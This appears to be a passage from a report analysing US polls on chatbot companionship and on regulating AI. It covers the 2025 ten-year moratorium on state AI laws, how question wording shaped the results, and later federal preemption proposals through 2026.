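| YouGov, Oct 2025 | Already has a deep emotional bond with a chatbot | 1% of adults |
| Gottfried and colleagues, Feb 2026 | Uses chatbots for emotional support | 10% of adults |
| YouGov, Jun 2026 | Has an ongoing friendship with a chatbot | 10% of adults |
| YouGov, Apr 2025 | Has ever talked to AI for companionship | 16% of adults |
| Elon University, May 2026 | Any of seven uses, including amusement, in six months | 27% of adult internet users |
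| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Has ever tried a chatbot designed for personal conversation | 72% of teenagers |

The surveys' results are closer when they use similar definitions. Of the companion users in Elon University's survey, 66% had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, but only 20% had used one when feeling lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Companion users made up 27% of adult internet users, so those last two groups were about 5% and 2% of adult internet users. The 31% of companion users who considered their chatbot a friend were about 8% of adult internet users, close to the 10% of all adults that YouGov found a month later.

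Respondents' age makes a similar difference. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a share for young adults that is twice the national share, so a survey limited to young people will find more companion users under any definition.

Different definitions can't explain every discrepancy. In a Vantage Point Counseling Services survey reported by The Independent, 28% of respondents said they had had an "intimate or romantic relationship" with a chatbot. YouGov's figure for romantic relationships was 1%, and Elon University's figure was only about 2% even for the looser category of romantic chat. The 28% is so far from both that it probably reflects an unusual sample or confusing answer options. YouGov's 1% is also uncertain because it represents about 55 of 5,484 respondents, few enough that joke answers and careless clicks could account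 for much of it.

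## Views on regulating AI and on the ten-year ban on state laws

About seven in ten Americans wanted more regulation of AI throughout 2025, and most opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Opinion leaned less heavily against preemption (federal law overriding or blocking state law) when pollsters left out the ten-year term, and many Americans preferred national rules to state ones.

### How much regulation Americans wanted

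YouGov asked whether AI should be regulated much more, somewhat more, the same as now, somewhat less, or much less. Some polls asked about AI alone, and others included it in a long list of industries.

| Poll | AI asked about | Much more | Somewhat more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 5–7, 2025 | Alone | 41% | 30% | 71% |
| Apr 23–25, 2025 | Alone | 38% | 35% | 73% |
| Aug 25–27, 2025 | Among 42 industries | 50% | 21% | 71% |
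| Mar 17–20, 2026 | Among 45 industries | 59% | 20% | 79% |
| Mar 31–Apr 2, 2026 | Alone | 48% | 27% | 75% |

The total share wanting more regulation barely changed in 2025, and support was already high in May 2024, when 74% favored "increasing regulation of AI technology" in YouGov's *Policy Support* (2024). Changes in how strongly people want regulation are harder to track. YouGov reported that the share wanting much more regulation rose from 34% in December 2024 to 41% in March 2025, slightly more than chance would explain.

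The jump from 38% in April to 50% in August is also too large to be chance, even though only 512 of the 1,108 August respondents were asked about AI. But the change in format could have caused it, because someone who has just decided that several ordinary industries need no new rules may feel more strongly that AI needs them.

Two polls from spring 2026 suggest how large this effect is. In YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), which listed AI among other items, 59% wanted much more regulation. Two weeks later, when YouGov asked about AI alone, 48% did. If the list format adds 11 points, the August figure corresponds to about 39% on the stand-alone question, almost the same as in April. That estimate could be off by about 9 points, so it is unclear whether demand for regulation grew between April and August. It did grow over the full year, with the stand-alone figure rising 10 points from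 April 2025 to April 2026.

Among the industries in the March 2026 list, AI had the largest share of people wanting much more regulation. Cryptocurrency came second at 44%, followed by health insurance (43%), pornography (41%) and firearms (40%). Only 24% wanted much more regulation of "technology". These answers measure how much change people want, not how strict they think the rules should end up. Tobacco, at 35%, already has many rules, so a person could want much more regulation of AI and still want tobacco to be more tightly controlled.

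The parties were closer on AI than on many other industries. In that poll, 69% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted much more regulation of AI, compared with 66% and 19% for firearms. In April 2025, YouGov found a wider difference by age, with 84% of people aged 65 and over wanting at least somewhat more regulation of AI, compared with 65% of adults under 30.

*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of respondents to a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in April 2025 favored strict government regulation of AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. It does not name the polling firm, but YouGov conducted the university's next poll, in July, so the April respondents may also have come from YouGov's panel. Party had no significant effect after accounting for ideology, age and other traits. Democrats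 and Republicans still differed by 12 points, though, and controlling for ideology can hide the effect of party because the two overlap so much.

### What the moratorium would have done

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201 contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Late changes exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

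Senate Republicans had to redesign the moratorium to fit reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about other policy out of such bills, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that his version called it a "temporary pause" and that the Senate parliamentarian found it compatible with the rule.

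Accounts differed on how much money a state would have risked by regulating AI. The revised text offered $500 million in new funds, which Eichen and colleagues describe as money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the government could also withdraw the $42.45 billion already committed to the states for broadband and attach the new conditions when it paid the money out again. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, thought a later revision fixed nearly all of these problems but still saw some risk to the existing broadband funds.

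Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) report in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* that supporters said companies faced a confusing patchwork of state laws and Congress needed time to write national ones. IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* quotes two advocates of preemption, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who argued that conflicting and costly state rules would weaken the United States in its competition with China. Some Democrats also supported the idea, including Governor Jared Polis of Colorado.

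Opponents replied that the moratorium would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes an objection from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who feared a decade with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

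Much of the dispute was thus about whether Congress would pass its own rules soon. If it did, the moratorium would have replaced many sets of rules with one, but otherwise AI would have gone largely unregulated in areas that only the states had covered.

### Polls on the moratorium before the vote

In its own poll on May 19–21, just before the House vote, YouGov found that 18% of adults supported "banning U.S. states from regulating artificial intelligence for the next 10 years", 56% opposed it and 27% were unsure (*Policy Support*, 2025). Opposition was strongest among Democrats (63%), but 55% of Republicans also opposed the ban and only 21% supported it.

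The question was one of fifteen about policy proposals, many of them linked to the Trump administration. Republicans opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws by 34 points. By margins of more than 20 points, they backed accepting a luxury jet from Qatar and denying the child tax credit to children if a parent has no Social Security number.

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that researches marriage and family life, commissioned a YouGov poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024. On June 18, the poll asked whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Toscano and Bailey (2025), in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, give these results:

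| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly support | 7% |
| Somewhat support | 11% |
| Somewhat oppose | 19% |
| Strongly oppose | 36% |
| Not sure | 27% |

Overall, 18% favored the moratorium and 55% opposed it. Toscano and Bailey report only margins for the results by vote and age. Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points and were more often unsure than Harris voters. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every age group, and by more than 7 to 1 among voters aged 18 to 34.

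The institute had criticized the moratorium for failing to protect children and families, so it had an interest in the result. But its question is reasonably fair. It gives no arguments for either side, offers balanced answers and describes the main effect correctly. "Block" sounds somewhat negative, and a question about a pause while Congress writes national rules would probably have drawn more support. The word also fits the House text better than the Senate's, which attached a financial cost to state regulation instead of forbidding it. YouGov's own poll found almost exactly the same split a month earlier, which is the best evidence that the sponsor did not shape the result.

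The two polls differ on young people, however. In YouGov's own poll, adults under 30 were the age group most favorable to the ban, with 25% for it and 52% against. The 7-to-1 margin in the other poll comes from a small part of a small sample. Roughly one in ten of its young voters must have supported the moratorium, perhaps fifteen or twenty people, so a few different answers would have changed the ratio a lot.

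Common Sense Media, a children's nonprofit that led a coalition of 77 organizations against the moratorium, commissioned a poll of 1,022 voters from the research firm Echelon Insights. The poll, conducted May 20–22, found 59% opposed and 25% in favor, according to Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*. Support was higher than in the YouGov polls, mainly because fewer people were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 70% were opposed, compared with about 75% in both YouGov polls.

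Other figures from the survey are much less reliable measures of opposition than the 59%. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 81% agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The statement combines several claims, uses loaded language and offers no opposing view. At least 6% of voters (81 + 25 − 100) must have both agreed with it and supported the ban. The 70% who agreed that Congress should not stop state regulation because this could weaken protections for children had likewise just read a reason to agree.

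### Whether public opinion moved the Senate

On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, then passed the rest of the bill with Vice President Vance's tie-breaking vote. The polls are consistent with the moratorium's removal, but they don't show that public opinion caused it.

IAPP reported bipartisan objections in the Senate as the bill arrived from the House. Common Sense Media's poll came out on May 29, after the first objections but early enough to encourage opponents. By June 9, Republican senator Josh Hawley was planning an amendment with Democrats to remove the provision, his office told Axios (*Budget bill tech provisions fracture Senate*, 2025). The Institute for Family Studies had not yet conducted its poll, and Toscano and Bailey published the results on June 25, six days before the vote.

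Senators also heard opposition from seventeen Republican governors and from state legislators and attorneys general of both parties. The law firm Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) credits the moratorium's removal to arguments about consumer protection and state sovereignty. Cantwell similarly argued in public that the Senate version forced states to choose between broadband and protecting consumers.

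Unpopularity alone did not stop the Senate from passing the rest of the bill. In June, Quinnipiac University's *Majority of Voters Oppose GOP Budget Bill* (2025) found that voters opposed the whole bill by 53% to 27%, nearly the same split as on the moratorium. But Republican voters supported the bill by 67% to 10% and opposed the moratorium. Republican senators therefore risked little with their own voters by dropping the moratorium, whereas rejecting the whole bill would have angered many of them. Public opinion probably contributed no more than this to the moratorium's removal.

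The 99–1 vote also makes the Senate look more united than it had been. The provision had serious Republican backing for weeks, and nearly all of its supporters must have voted to remove it once it was clear it would fail.

### Later attempts to block state laws

Efforts to block state AI laws continued after the vote. AIP's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of 2025* (2025) describes a House bill, introduced on September 16, that proposed another temporary moratorium on certain state AI laws. In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025), from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), announced a letter urging Congress to refuse. A leaked draft executive order would also have had federal agencies challenge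 state AI laws, and Trump signed a similar order in December.

The new push led to more polls. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) found that 57% of voters opposed adding preemption to a military spending bill and 19% supported it. In its own figures, only 43% of Trump voters were opposed, with 25% in favor and 32% unsure, which contradicts the institute's claim of majority opposition "across parties". Voters aged 18 to 34 were opposed by 61% to 22%. That is less than 3 to 1, which is another sign that June's 7-to-1 margin was a fluke.

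Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group that campaigned against preemption, commissioned an online poll of 2,257 likely voters, conducted on November 24–25. A smaller majority opposed a bill to stop states from passing AI laws. On November 26, YouGov (2025) asked 14,928 adults about "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI". If the answers are in the same order as when YouGov repeated the question the next spring, 34% were in favor and 36% opposed.

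| Poll | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 2025 | Ban on state regulation for 10 years | 18% | 56% | 27% |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | 25% | 59% | 16% |
| Toscano and Bailey, Jun 2025 | Law blocking state regulation for ten years | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, Nov 2025 | Block on state regulation in a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
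| Demand Progress, Nov 2025 | Bill preventing states from passing AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| YouGov, Nov 2025 | Federal government blocking state AI laws | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| YouGov, Mar 31–Apr 2, 2026 | Federal government blocking state AI laws | 31% | 40% | 30% |

Wording probably explains much of the spread. Support was between 18% and 25% when the question mentioned ten years or an unrelated military bill, and between 31% and 35% when it mentioned neither. Ten years is a long time in a fast-moving field, and some people may dislike attaching a policy to an unrelated bill. The phrase "federal government" may also have made people think of federal rules replacing state ones.

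Opinion may also have shifted, especially among Republicans, as Trump promoted preemption. In Demand Progress's poll, 41% of Republicans favored it, about twice the share in YouGov's May poll. But the two polls' questions differ too much to tell whether opinion changed or the wording caused the difference. Answers to the questions that YouGov repeated word for word did not clearly change between November and spring 2026.

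### National rules instead of state rules

People can oppose a ban on state laws and still prefer national ones. In a November 2025 poll for the technology industry group TechNet (2025), 71% preferred "a single national development policy" for AI, while 29% preferred fifty states each mandating their own. The poll offered no "both" or "not sure" option, and fifty separate mandates sounds unattractive. Common Sense Media had asked a question more favorable to the states in May, and 73% of voters wanted both state and federal governments to regulate AI.

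In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a more neutral question and found a narrower preference, with 52% of Americans wanting the federal government to take the lead. In the same survey, 65% said government had done too little to regulate AI and only 8% said too much, so preferring federal leadership does not mean wanting fewer rules.

Congress has since considered a trade of this kind. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which combined preemption with federal oversight. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years instead of ten. In return, leading AI companies would have to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within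 hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

YouGov's questions about blocking state laws don't mention any federal rules in exchange, so the results can't show how the public would judge a bill that combined the two. The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described EPIC's fight against federal preemption. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory, but thought the new Congress might pass a federal standard.
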